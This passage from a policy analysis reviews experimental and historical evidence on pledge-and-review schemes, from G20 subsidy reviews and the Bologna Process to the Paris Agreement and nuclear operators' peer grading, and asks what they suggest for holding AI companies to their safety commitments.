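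*Making and breaking promises* (Koch and Lange, 2026) also found that review raised pledges without necessarily improving later cooperation. When players had to pledge before they knew what contributing would cost them, review increased contributions in groups whose members had similar costs, but not in groups that mixed high-cost and low-cost players. Graders mostly looked at how much someone contributed and tended to ignore what it had cost. If AI companies graded one another in this way, a small developer could make a bigger sacrifice than a rich one and still get a worse grade.

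### Two designs that worked better

Review had a clearer effect when players could reject one another's pledges. In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) paired students in Auckland, New Zealand, for 20 rounds, with new random pairs each round. Each student had 12 units, and every unit contributed paid each player 0.75 units. In the ordinary game, contributions took effect immediately. In the version with review, the players pledged first, and the pledges took effect only if both approved them. Otherwise both kept their 12 units.

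Contributions averaged 5.5 units with this approval stage and 2.6 without it, and payoffs were about 10 percent higher. Contributions usually decline when people play such games repeatedly, but here they held up for all 20 rounds. Lippert and Tremewan attribute this to conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do. The vote let them offer a lot without risking exploitation. It also let them punish others at little loss to themselves. If one player pledged all 12 units and the other only six, a veto reduced the generous player's payoff by 1.5 units and the other player's by 7.5.

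The approval stage was less effective when players faced different payoffs from a failed agreement. Contributions then averaged about 3.4 units, not reliably more than in the ordinary game, although payoffs still improved. A bigger limitation for AI pledges is that the computer carried out every approved pledge, so nobody could break one. The experiment supports conditional agreements, in which a company accepts a costly restriction only if its rivals accept comparable ones, but it does not show that companies would keep those agreements.

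Disapproval alone can also change conduct, at least for a while. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, had groups of four in the United States and France play a contribution game for 30 rounds. In the middle ten rounds, members of some groups could pay to fine each other. Members of other groups could only assign points to express disapproval, at no cost to anyone.

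Players had 20 units per round and at first contributed about six. The average rose to 11.1 with fines and 9.0 with disapproval. Fines and disapproval worked about equally well for the first five rounds, but by the tenth fines worked clearly better. When Masclet and colleagues removed both options, average contributions fell in every group. Disapproval also depended on continuing relationships. Players who met new partners each round contributed only 5.0 units on average while they could express disapproval.

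These results favour regular review over a single assessment, but also suggest that the influence of review wears off. Del Ponte and colleagues, surveying this and later experiments, concluded that the effect of peer evaluation ranges from none to mildly positive, fades with time and is weaker than that of financial penalties. But ten rounds in a laboratory take minutes, so we can't infer from them how many annual reviews would pass before companies stopped caring.

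### How pledges and criticism affect public opinion

Unlike the anonymous players in laboratory games, governments and companies have to answer to outsiders. Survey experiments test part of this accountability by giving randomly chosen groups different accounts of the same policy.

In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2020) asked 2,230 American adults to imagine that the United States had either stayed out of the Paris Agreement or joined it and pledged to cut emissions by 25 percent. Laws that would achieve this cut would cost each household $32 a month. When the alternative was to do nothing, the pledge raised support for these laws from 64 to 78 percent. When the alternative was a 10 percent cut costing $10 a month, the pledge raised support for the larger cut from 36 to 65 percent.

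In a further experiment, the government pledged only 10 percent. Support for the larger cut over the smaller one was then 28 percent, lower than with no pledge. People seemed to treat the pledge as the standard for judging policy, so a weak pledge made weak action look adequate. Support for the 25 percent cut was also lower after a 30 percent pledge than after a 25 percent pledge. The 10 percent result suggests that an AI company could use a modest safety pledge to reduce public demand for stronger measures.

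Criticism can lower public approval of a government that falls short of its promise. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz described a government that had promised a 25 percent cut and delivered 5 percent. Approval was 64 percent if nobody criticised it and 42 percent if other countries said it should be ashamed. Approval for full compliance without criticism was 73 percent. Keeping the whole promise rather than a fifth of it therefore raised approval by only 9 points if nobody criticised the government, but by about 30 if other countries criticised it only for falling short.

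Only 17 percent approved of a government that did nothing, and criticism made almost no difference to that. Criticizing a government for partial compliance lowered its approval by 22 points, but by only 8 if the government apologized and promised to do better. A company could respond to a bad review the same way, so somebody would have to check later whether it kept its promise.

Public disapproval also requires an audience that cares about the commitment. In *Do Pledges Bind?*, Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) asked 2,013 Americans to choose between hypothetical presidential candidates. Candidates who refused to meet the national climate pledge lost about 6 points of vote share overall and 13 among Democrats, but none among Republicans. AI companies do not stand for election, so the pressure would have to come from customers, employees and investors, whose behavior these surveys did not test.

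### From students to AI companies

AI companies differ from the people in these experiments in several ways, some of which make review look more promising.

- Repeated dealings favour review. The same few companies keep meeting, and disapproval worked better among continuing partners in Masclet and colleagues' experiment. But the players in Singapore also stayed in the same groups, and evaluation did not reduce their output, so repetition is not enough by itself.
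- Public reputation probably favours review too. Del Ponte and colleagues note that their players' reputations ended with the game, whereas a country's image is under scrutiny for much longer and with larger consequences. The same is true of a well-known company. The danger is that a company with a valuable reputation also has more reason to make promises it cannot fail to keep.
- Small numbers cut both ways. Incentives to free-ride generally grow with group size, which favours a pledge among six companies over one among 200 countries. But one holdout matters more in a small group. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, groups that made catastrophe certain had 1.66 early free riders on average, against 0.09 in the successful groups. Other players saw the low contributions and reduced their own.
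- Large stakes count against review. The participants in Singapore earned an average of 10.70 Singapore dollars, about US$8. A person may give up a few cents to avoid a bad grade, but a company is less likely to give up a market lead worth billions. It can also spend months and hire lawyers to find the easiest acceptable pledge, whereas the players in Singapore took about seven seconds to choose their output.
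- Hidden conduct counts heavily against review. The computer showed every player exactly what the others had done. Reviewers of AI companies would often see far less, and so would have less to disapprove of.

Competition could make the results even worse. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race to develop a technology. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it increased a player's own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often players chose it. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and they also tended to choose it more often when they fell behind.

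That experiment included neither pledges nor review, so it offers only indirect evidence about them. If companies react as these players did, a review that reveals one company's broken promise could lead its rivals to break theirs. Credible evidence that the other companies were still keeping their promises might encourage rivals to keep theirs too, but reviewers would need enough access to provide it.

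## What happened when governments reviewed each other's promises

Governments that review one another see less than the players in the laboratory could, but have far more at stake. In 2009 the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, promised to phase out certain fossil fuel subsidies. Under the Bologna Process, which began in 1999, European governments agreed to make their university systems compatible. Members of the Open Government Partnership (OGP) draw up plans to make their governments more transparent, and parties to the 2015 Paris Agreement set their own climate targets. The Paris Agreement is a binding treaty that mainly obliges its parties to submit targets and report on them, but it doesn't oblige them to hit those targets.

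| Promise | Who reviews | Calendar | What they measure | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 fossil fuel subsidies | Other governments, with the OECD in the chair | No fixed cycle; volunteers come forward in pairs | Which subsidies a country has and what it plans to do about them | Nothing |
| Bologna Process | A follow-up group of ministries, peer groups and an EU education network | Ministers meet every few years and receive a progress report | Mostly national laws and rules, plus some statistics | Reminders and a poor grade in a public scorecard |
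| Open Government Partnership | An independent reporting mechanism | Once per action plan, at several stages | How a government drew up its plan and whether it carried it out | A procedural review, then possibly inactive status |
| Paris Agreement | Expert teams and other parties | New targets every five years, progress reports every two | Reporting, and progress towards a country's own target | A conversation with a committee that cannot punish |

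### Fossil fuel subsidies: a review for volunteers

Skovgaard (2021), in *The G20 and Fossil Fuel Subsidies*, traces how the wording of the G20 pledge became so loose. The leaders agreed to "phase out and rationalize over the medium term inefficient fossil fuel subsidies", but did not define "subsidies", "inefficient" or "medium term". The American draft had a five-year deadline, which China insisted on removing. Brazil, Russia, India and China also got the word "rationalize" added. The G20 decides by consensus, and Saudi Arabia and others had blocked earlier attempts to discuss the subject, so a stricter text might never have passed. A few months later, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) adopted a similar pledge, which brought in 11 more countries, and it later ran its own voluntary peer reviews.

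From 2010 the G20 members reported each year on their own fossil-fuel subsidies. They could not agree on common definitions, so each country used its own. Earth Track's *G20 Fossil-Fuel Subsidy Phase Out*, an early evaluation of these reports, found that eight of the 20 members claimed to have nothing to phase out. Two of the eight, Japan and the United Kingdom, supplied no information. According to other studies, some members that reported very little had tens of billions of dollars in subsidies. The evaluation also found that no country had begun a reform specifically because of the pledge to phase out subsidies. It recommended standard forms, a board that could send back incomplete reports, and research into a suitable secretariat.

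Aldy (2015), in *Policy Surveillance in the G-20 Fossil Fuel Subsidies Agreement*, saw more promise in the arrangement. Rich and developing countries had committed to the same objective, published their plans and agreed to let international organisations review them, which the UN climate negotiations had not managed before. Aldy thought climate negotiators could learn from this. But the first G20 peer reviews did not appear until 2016, so Aldy was judging the design more than its results.

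G20 leaders had asked their finance ministers in 2012 to explore voluntary peer reviews, and the G20 settled on a method in 2013. An advanced and an emerging economy are reviewed together, so that neither can complain of double standards. Each writes a report on its own subsidies, and the other country then examines it with the OECD and a few more governments or international bodies. *All Change and No Change*, an assessment by IISD, a think tank that campaigns for subsidy reform, lists what the first three pairs disclosed.

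| Country | Review published | Subsidies identified | What was due to happen to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2016 | $14.5 billion | A reform plan with a timeline |
| United States | 2016 | $8.2 billion | No phase-out plan, as Congress would have to act |
| Germany | 2017 | 22 measures, $17.6 billion | Two to end in 2018, under an existing EU commitment |
| Mexico | 2017 | 10 measures, $2.6 billion | Two already gone, as part of wider energy reforms |
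| Indonesia | 2019 | Fuel and electricity prices held below market level | Praise for earlier reforms, although subsidies had since crept back |
| Italy | 2019 | 39 measures, over €13 billion | Nearly all were tax breaks |

Ten years after the pledge, six members had published a review. Argentina and Canada had announced theirs in 2018 but had not published them by late 2019. All six had already admitted to having inefficient subsidies. The British government refused to take part because, by its own definition, it had none. Peer review also replaced compulsory reports, which were a weaker check. According to Skovgaard, some members still gave updates at expert meetings, but by 2020 members had not agreed to make reports compulsory again. A country that denied having inefficient subsidies therefore faced less scrutiny than it had before peer review.

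The US review produced a longer list of subsidies, but it is much less clear that it changed any policy. In 2014 the US government gave the G20 a list of its subsidies. While preparing for the peer review, officials from several agencies searched again and found five more. The reviewers then argued for including another, federal support for inland waterways that mainly carry fossil fuels. The government could reform three of the five new items without Congress, and did so in 2014 and 2016, but officials told Skovgaard that the Department of the Interior had decided on these changes separately and well before the review. The Trump administration later weakened two of the three reforms.

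In Indonesia, the review pushed the government to collect data on its subsidies to fossil fuel producers. Finance officials said that failing to meet the pledge would be embarrassing. Yet Indonesia had made its big cuts to petrol and diesel subsidies years before its review, for budgetary reasons. India disliked the G20's treatment of subsidies as a climate issue and had not gone through a review. It still cut its oil and gas subsidies from $26.1 billion in 2014 to $5.5 billion in 2017, partly because oil prices fell.

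Skovgaard also checked whether the public heard about the pledge, using two leading newspapers per country from 2009 to 2019. Few articles on subsidy reform connected the country's own subsidies to the G20: 6 out of 100 in the United States, 1 out of 138 in India and 1 out of 310 in Indonesia. The American papers did not cover the peer review of the United States. Britain had the most articles making the connection, 23 out of 156, although it had refused a review. In 2013 a British parliamentary committee used the pledge against the government, arguing that the reduced sales tax on energy bills was a £3.6 billion subsidy. Ministers did not give way, but they had to keep defending their definition of a subsidy. In this case domestic politicians made more use of the pledge than foreign reviewers did.

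The total value of subsidies is a poor measure of the pledge's success. In 2019 IISD put subsidies in G20 countries at about $150 billion a year. The International Energy Agency, which counts only consumer subsidies but covers the whole world, estimated $493 billion for 2014 and calculated that the figure would have been $610 billion without the reforms since 2009. But a chapter in Skovgaard and van Asselt's *The International Politics of Fossil Fuel Subsidies and Their Reform* (2018) points out that comparable older data barely exist, so we can't tell whether reform sped up after the pledge. The agency's method compares what consumers pay with a market reference price, so its total can jump when oil prices rise even if no government changes its policy. The total passed $1 trillion in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

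### The Bologna Process: a standing follow-up group

The Bologna Process has a permanent group to follow up on commitments, which the G20 lacked. Ministers from 29 countries signed the Bologna Declaration in 1999, and the European Higher Education Area (EHEA) that grew out of it now covers 49 higher education systems. Members promised comparable bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees, mutual recognition of qualifications and shared standards for checking university quality.

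The Bologna Follow-up Group runs the process between ministerial conferences. Its members are the national ministries and the European Commission, and organisations of universities, students, teaching unions and quality agencies take part as consultative members. Attendance at the group's online meeting in March 2026 was good for a voluntary process in its 27th year. According to EHEA's *Minutes of the XCIX BFUG Meeting* (2026), only four countries were absent, not counting Russia and Belarus, whose membership is suspended.

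A separate body, the EU education information network Eurydice, measures each country's progress. It sends every ministry a questionnaire and compiles the answers and other statistics into an implementation report, which grades each country by name on a colour scale from dark green to red. Ministries had until 4 May 2026 to reply for the next edition. Moldpres' *Chișinău and Iași to become European education hubs in 2027* reports that the ministers will meet in Moldova and Romania on 26 and 27 May 2027. The grading comes close to the ranking that the OECD warned could start diplomatic quarrels, but it is based on indicators published in advance, and ministers have kept asking for the reports.

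By 2018 the ministers recognised that many countries had still not carried out some of the most basic agreements. They picked out three "key commitments":

- degrees in three levels, built on a common credit system (ECTS) and described in a national qualifications framework;
- compliance with the Lisbon Recognition Convention, a treaty on the fair recognition of foreign qualifications;
- quality assurance that follows the shared European standards.

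The governments set up a peer group for each commitment. Every country agreed to join at least one group for 2021–2024, to get help or to give it, and many joined two or three. The groups hold meetings and seminars, arrange staff visits and write guidelines on difficult points. They do not judge individual members. The results below come from the final draft of the groups' own report, EHEA's *Bologna Implementation Coordination Group 2021-2024*, which relies on Eurydice's scorecards.

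| Number of higher education systems with | 2018 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All main principles of the recognition treaty in national law | 18 | 23 | 31 |
| The treaty's article on refugees' qualifications in national law | 16 | 21 | 29 |
| Automatic recognition of degrees (top two grades) | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| The credit system (top grade) | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| A national qualifications framework (top grade) | 28 | 30 | 32 |
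| Quality assurance in line with the standards (top two grades) | 34 | 36 | 32 |
| Openness to foreign quality agencies (top grade) | 12 | 21 | 23 |

The apparent decline in quality assurance may be partly because the 2018 and 2020 figures include Russia and Belarus and the 2024 figures do not. Most of the other rows improve. The largest gains since 2020 came from writing the recognition treaty's principles into national law, although countries that had ratified the treaty were already bound to respect those principles. Accepting one another's degrees automatically, without examining each case, requires more trust. The number of good grades for this hardly changed after 2020, and the number of systems with the worst grade rose from 3 to 14.

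The improvements are hard to attribute to the peer groups, who say in their own report that nobody can measure how much of the progress was due to them. The timing is also inconclusive. The score for the credit system rose sharply in the groups' first two years, which is fast for a change in national policy, but did not change during their next term. The scores for the recognition treaty rose in both periods.

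The report also says that countries that were behind on the key commitments were "not always assiduous partners" in the groups. Some asked to join and then sent nobody, while others sent keen delegates whose work led to no change in law or practice at home. The report concludes, roughly as Comley did about economic reviews, that peer groups cannot do their job if the countries themselves are not committed to making changes. The method therefore gives the least help to the countries that need it most.

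To deal with this, the report recommended that each country publish an implementation plan after every ministerial conference. The new plans were due in May 2025. EHEA's *3rd Bologna Coordination Implementation Group meeting (BICG)* (2025) records that 39 of the 49 plans had arrived by October. Bulgaria and Latvia, which were helping to lead the work, were among the ten countries whose plans were missing. Latvia blamed changes in personnel. The late countries got another reminder, and two more plans arrived between the follow-up group's December and March meetings.

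These lapses look more like the result of overstretched officials, as the managerial camp would expect, than like cheating. The same minutes mention small countries that named a topic as a priority but could not spare anyone to join the group working on it. But the plans have little force. When the European Commission asked in February 2026 what would follow from them, the secretariat answered that they were a tool for transparency and peer learning, not a formal monitoring mechanism, according to EHEA's *4th Bologna Coordination Implementation Group (BICG) meeting* (2026). The secretariat had compiled everything the countries reported without judging whether it was adequate. One co-chair wanted the group to discuss the "elephant in the room", universities' frustration with ministers who promise a lot and deliver little.

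Bologna has done something closer to real peer review on a small scale. About a decade ago the European Students' Union led reviews of individual countries, and the head of the secretariat credits them with inspiring new policies in Armenia, Latvia and Croatia. In 2025 a project on access for disadvantaged students offered such reviews again. Only a few countries showed interest at first, and the project eventually selected three.

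#### The 20 percent target

Most Bologna promises concern laws and procedures, which a ministry can report as done. In 2009 the ministers also set a target for results, which was for at least 20 percent of graduates to have studied or trained abroad by 2020.

Eurydice's *The European Higher Education Area in 2024* (2024) reports that 8.4 percent of graduates in the academic year 2020/21, or 569,860 people, had studied abroad. Of all graduates, 4.8 percent had gone abroad for part of a degree and 3.6 percent for a whole degree. Only San Marino, Andorra, Luxembourg and Cyprus passed 20 percent, and all four have small systems whose students often have to leave to find a course. France reached 19.2 percent, Germany 16.1 percent and Türkiye only 0.8 percent.

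The figure is probably too low. The pandemic kept many students at home that year, several countries had no data on shorter stays, and the count leaves out Europeans who graduated in the United States. Eurydice therefore advises against reading a trend into it. Still, the true share would have to be more than double the reported figure to meet the target.

Nothing happened to the countries that fell short. In November 2020, before these data existed, the ministers had reaffirmed the 20 percent target. They also promised that all students would be able to experience "some form of mobility", which could be virtual. This promise was added to the old target and did not weaken it, but a government could keep the new promise without any student going abroad.

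In 2003 ministers agreed to let students take their grants and loans with them to another country. Two decades later, Eurydice found that most systems had not followed this up, and the pandemic cannot explain so long a delay. A ministry that pays for courses abroad spends its own budget on foreign universities, whereas a new clause on recognition costs it little. Those who favor enforcement would expect this pattern. It suggests that twenty years of reports, all of which named the systems that lagged, had limited influence on whether governments kept promises that cost money.

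The scorecards also favour what is easy to record. *Bologna Process Implementation Report 2024*, a presentation by Eurydice analyst Crosier (2024), notes that countries scored best on student funding and guidance, but that the indicators show only whether such measures exist, not whether they work. An AI scorecard that gives credit for having a safety framework has the same limitation.

#### Belarus and its roadmap

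Belarus is the only country for which the Bologna Process set an individual timetable. It joined in 2015, 16 years after the process began and despite serious doubts about academic freedom there, on the condition that it carry out a roadmap of reforms with deadlines. The follow-up group appointed advisers to help and had to report back to ministers in 2018.

According to Isaacs's *Report to the BFUG Board on progress in EHEA implementation by Belarus*, the advisers reported in 2018 that Belarus had made "some limited progress" and would not complete the roadmap on time. They proposed a special support procedure. Belarus replied that only its parliament could pass laws and that it did not want a special status. The ministers then accepted a strategic action plan for 2018–2020 that Belarus had proposed itself, even though it had not met the earlier conditions of its membership.

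Some reforms did follow. The education minister approved a national qualifications framework at the end of 2019, and officials scheduled an independent quality agency for 2022. In September 2020 Isaacs judged that the work was moving, but had gone significantly slower than agreed. Belarus reported seminars and workshops as progress, while the board wanted new laws.

Isaacs nevertheless thought the case strongly confirmed the value of peer support, because Belarusian delegates had found it liberating to learn that other countries struggled with the same reforms, and acted more decisively afterwards. Isaacs had watched these meetings as the follow-up group's vice-chair, so the evidence is first-hand but comes from someone with a stake in the method. Isaacs also credited the World Bank, which imposed its own discipline while preparing a large loan for education reform. EaP CSF's *Bologna Report*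 (2020), an outside assessment by Belarusian civil society groups, was harsher. It found that the government was not implementing the area's academic values and was restricting information about its plan.

The other members eventually suspended Belarus in 2022, along with Russia, because of the invasion of Ukraine. So they had the power to exclude a country, but they had not used it over seven years of missed reforms.

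#### Keeping the follow-up going

The follow-up group has had trouble keeping its own procedures running. Countries are supposed to certify that their qualifications frameworks fit the European one, and they used to send their reports to a network under the Council of Europe, but that network closed. In October 2025, with seven countries planning to submit reports, the secretariat pointed out that no body was responsible for receiving them. The coordinators proposed giving the job to one of the peer groups. The follow-up group has since endorsed guidelines for the reports (EHEA, 2026).

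The secretariat has moved every two or three years to the country hosting the next conference, and that country has supplied the staff. In March 2026, after more than a quarter of a century without a permanent office, the members approved a long-term secretariat in Romania, as Stan and Panaitescu (2026) reported in *Romania to host long-term secretariat of European Higher Education Area*. In the debate beforehand, most speakers wanted richer members to pay more, while Italy wanted equal fees and contributions from the consultative members too.

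### The Open Government Partnership: independent judges, reluctant members

The Open Government Partnership, which eight governments founded in 2011, separates those who assess members' commitments from those who decide how to act on the assessments. Each member works with civil society groups to write an action plan of concrete commitments, such as publishing data on public contracts. The partnership says its Independent Reporting Mechanism issues a brief before the government drafts the plan, a review of the finished plan and a report on the results. Other member governments do not write these assessments, and the government under review does not negotiate them.

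Members choose their own commitments, so they could raise their completion rates by promising less, as the players in Singapore did. To correct for this, the mechanism also assesses how much change a commitment could bring about.

The deadlines are lenient. Albania's plan, for instance, ran until December 2025, and the final date for its successor was a year later. If a government breaks the rules, reviewers can find that it acted "contrary to process". If this happens repeatedly, the Open Government Partnership can place the country under procedural review. A subcommittee on rules and standards can then recommend that the steering committee declare the country inactive, according to the partnership's *Government Steering Committee Members*. The steering committee, made up of governments and civil society representatives, declared Turkey inactive in 2016, after the country had failed to deliver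 a new plan since 2014.

The partnership was more hesitant with the United States, a founding member. A campaigner's response to the *United States' 2022-2024 Results Report* quotes a 2023 letter from the partnership's chief executive at the time. The chief executive confirmed that the US had not met the minimum requirements for carrying out its 2019–2022 plan and noted that it had already acted contrary to process while drafting the plan, but decided against a procedural review.

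In March 2025 eleven civil society organisations asked the Open Government Partnership to put the United States under review for rolling back existing commitments. The steering committee declined, citing a lack of precedent, according to Howard's *Formal request to Open Government Partnership* (2025). Howard was one of the campaigners behind the request, so this is one side's account. The United States left the partnership in January 2026 (America Labs, *Statement on US Government Quitting Open Gov't Partnership*, 2026). An earlier review might not have kept it in. But the independent reviewers had done their work, and the process failed when other members had to act on the findings against a powerful government.

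Open Government Partnership's *Temporary Suspension of the Enforcement of Time Bound Minimum Requirements* (2025) suspended enforcement of requirements with a fixed timetable, such as how often a government must meet civil society groups. The subcommittee reasonably argued that punctuality may be a poor measure of how inclusive the process was. Reviewers still record missed dates, but a missed date alone no longer counts as acting contrary to process. In December 2025 the subcommittee discussed a wider overhaul of the action plans to make the process easier to use, according to the agenda of Open Government Partnership's *Criteria & Standards Call* (2025).

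### The Paris Agreement: most countries file late

Under the Paris Agreement, each country submits a new climate plan every five years, and each plan should go further than the last. Every two years it also reports on its emissions and its progress. A team of experts reviews the report, and other countries can question the government in public. The experts may check whether a country is on course to meet its target, but they are not allowed to judge whether the target is adequate. A separate exercise every five years, the global stocktake, assesses the collective progress of all countries but does not rate individual ones.

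Only 13 of the 195 parties submitted their third round of plans by the deadline of 10 February 2025. The UN climate secretariat urged the rest to file by September, in time for its report on the combined effect of the plans. That report, published in October 2025, covered only 64 parties, which produced about 30 percent of global emissions. More than 100 had filed by the annual climate conference in November. The conference probably worked better as a deadline than the official date, because governments had to appear there in front of one another and the press.

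The agreement has a committee to deal with countries that file late or not at all, and it must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. When a country has not submitted a plan, the committee opens a discussion with it. The committee can help the country find technical or financial support, recommend an action plan and publish findings of fact, but it cannot fine a member or suspend its rights. Some countries may have been late because they lacked capacity, since a national climate plan needs data and modelling that poor countries often don't have. That explanation is weaker for the European Union, China and India, which also missed the February deadline.

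Meeting the deadline was also a poor indicator of commitment. The United States was among the 13 that met it, submitting its plan in December 2024. A month later a new president ordered the country's withdrawal from the agreement, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

The climate plans also contain little about the G20's promise. Only 14 countries mentioned fossil fuel subsidy reform in their plans before the 2015 Paris conference, according to the chapter in Skovgaard and van Asselt. Governments had made the two promises in different forums, and the reviewers in one forum had no duty to ask about the promise made in the other.

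### Did review bring transparency and learning?

People who work on these reviews often reply that missed targets are the wrong way to judge them. Skovgaard thinks the G20 reviews are best understood as chances to learn and as a way to get governments to admit that a policy is a subsidy. Bologna officials make a similar case for their peer groups.

The claim about transparency is the better supported of the two. The five additional American subsidies are good evidence because the same administration produced both the shorter and the longer list within about a year, and an official involved said that the search took place in anticipation of the review. Indonesia's new data on producers also support the claim, and Bologna's scorecards let any student or journalist look up which promises a government has kept. But the G20 members that volunteered for review were already fairly open, and the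 method did nothing to expose the members with the most to hide, which did not volunteer.

One could test this more widely using the OECD's own estimates of fossil fuel subsidies, which include countries that deny having any. If peer review increases openness, the gap between a country's own list and the OECD's should shrink more after its review than it does in similar countries that had no review in the same years. If the gap shrinks equally fast in both groups, the cause would more likely be better statistics or pressure from campaigners.

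The evidence for learning comes mostly from participants' own reports. In February 2026 a co-chair of the quality assurance group told EHEA's coordinators that participation was high and feedback positive, but that the effect on national policy was still hard to measure. A few months earlier, the head of the secretariat had complained that quality agencies were coming to the meetings but too few ministries were. If so, those who are learning may not have the power to change the law.

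Most of the data for a better test of Bologna's peer groups already exists. Countries joined different groups, and Eurydice has graded the key commitments in several rounds. If the groups work, countries in the quality assurance group should improve more on quality assurance than countries outside it, and more than they themselves improve on topics whose groups they did not join. The groups' effect would still be hard to isolate, since a ministry may join a group because it is already planning a reform, and EU money pays for many of the groups' activities as well as other reforms in the same countries.

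Two changes to the procedure would help with the first problem. When more countries want a review than the organisers can handle, the organisers could draw lots to decide who goes first, then compare the countries reviewed early with those still waiting. With three or four countries at a time, this would take many years to yield a clear answer. The organisers could also ask each government to list confidentially, before its review, the reforms it expects to make over the next three years. Reforms on that list would not count as evidence that the review worked. Reforms that first appeared in the reviewers' recommendations and later became law would be much harder to explain without the review.

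## Whether competitors can review each other candidly

Governments reveal few secrets when they review one another's laws, but a frank review could do much more harm to AI companies, which sell rival products and guard their methods. Two American industries have tried to regulate themselves, with very different results. Nuclear operators inspect and grade one another's plants. Chemical companies adopted a shared code after a disaster, but for years each company assessed itself.

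### How nuclear operators grade one another

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict federal standards, but it also told the industry to set and police its own. In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, attributed the industry's new unity partly to fear of its worst members. Operators that had largely kept to themselves before the accident now knew that another meltdown at any plant could ruin the rest.

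After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team worked for INPO permanently, and a third were on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other operators for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up its findings and discussing them with INPO's president. On site, it watched the staff handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, engineering and training.

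INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, usually in November, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operators in a private room and told them every site's grade. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and only 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. At the dinner, which had a wider audience, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 and did not mention the others.

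The meetings seem to have held the executives' attention. Michael Morris, whose company ran dozens of power plants, told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was going on at his nuclear plant but knew less about two of his coal units.

A bad grade also costs money. The operators insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers site damage and the cost of interruptions. NEIL sees INPO's ratings and charges well-rated plants less. An operator that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it would replace INPO's oversight, and would probably put its coverage at risk. As of 2010, none had tried. Because the policyholders of a mutual insurer pay for one another's accidents, each operator also has a financial reason to want accurate grades.

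INPO's authority took time to develop. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where some employees slept on the job. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little, INPO scheduled more inspections and sent more letters. These concerns prompted the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to shut the plant. An INPO panel then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The National Commission treats this episode, which culminated in 1988, as the moment the industry learned that INPO had real power. But that was more than three years after the first reports, and the NRC had needed to step in to close the plant.

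The public never sees the grades. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, INPO officials feared that publicity would make operators defensive and less open with inspectors. They also feared that operators would try to avoid criticism by aiming for the legal minimum, when INPO wanted them to aim higher. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports on the plants they oversaw, but could not take copies or base regulatory action on them.

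This secrecy left the public less informed. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the operators privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

INPO still works in much the same way. It describes its current methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. It has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, and it expected to borrow some 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025. Since 2014 it has also monitored plants between visits, and it now sends smaller teams to those that perform well. If an operator ignores its findings, INPO can go to the chief executive, then to the board, and finally suspend the company's membership. If it learns that an operator has broken federal rules and not reported it,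 INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

### Did INPO make the plants safer?

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time. By the late 2000s they ran more than 90 percent of the time, and operators gave INPO much of the credit. Automatic emergency shutdowns also became much less common. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's influence and linked it to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

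These figures measure reliability more directly than safety. The two are related, since an unplanned shutdown often means something has gone wrong, but a reactor can run smoothly for years with a dangerous flaw that nobody has noticed.

INPO's effect is also hard to separate from everything else that changed. Every American nuclear operator has belonged to it continuously, so there are no non-members to compare them with. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, attributes the previous 20 years of improvement to the operators' own safety culture, a strong federal regulator, INPO, and rules that concentrate on the largest risks. Operators also earn more when their reactors run without interruption, so they had reason to improve even if nobody graded them.

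The regulator has also adjusted its own work to INPO's. In 1981 the NRC sent teams to examine the management of ten plants, twice as many as the year before. It then cut back to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar evaluations, which NRC staff considered more comprehensive than the NRC's own. In the mid-1980s a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled a safety system at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, although one of the NRC's teams had inspected the plant in 1984. The NRC concluded that it had to examine the hardware as well as the management. INPO's evaluations resembled the ones the NRC had cut back, so they may also have missed problems with hardware.

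The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has also questioned whether an organisation funded by the industry, as INPO is, can be impartial. It has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too gently. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, concedes that INPO's success is unexpected for a body funded by the companies it oversees. INPO's first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, may have helped, as he was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an extraordinary safety record.

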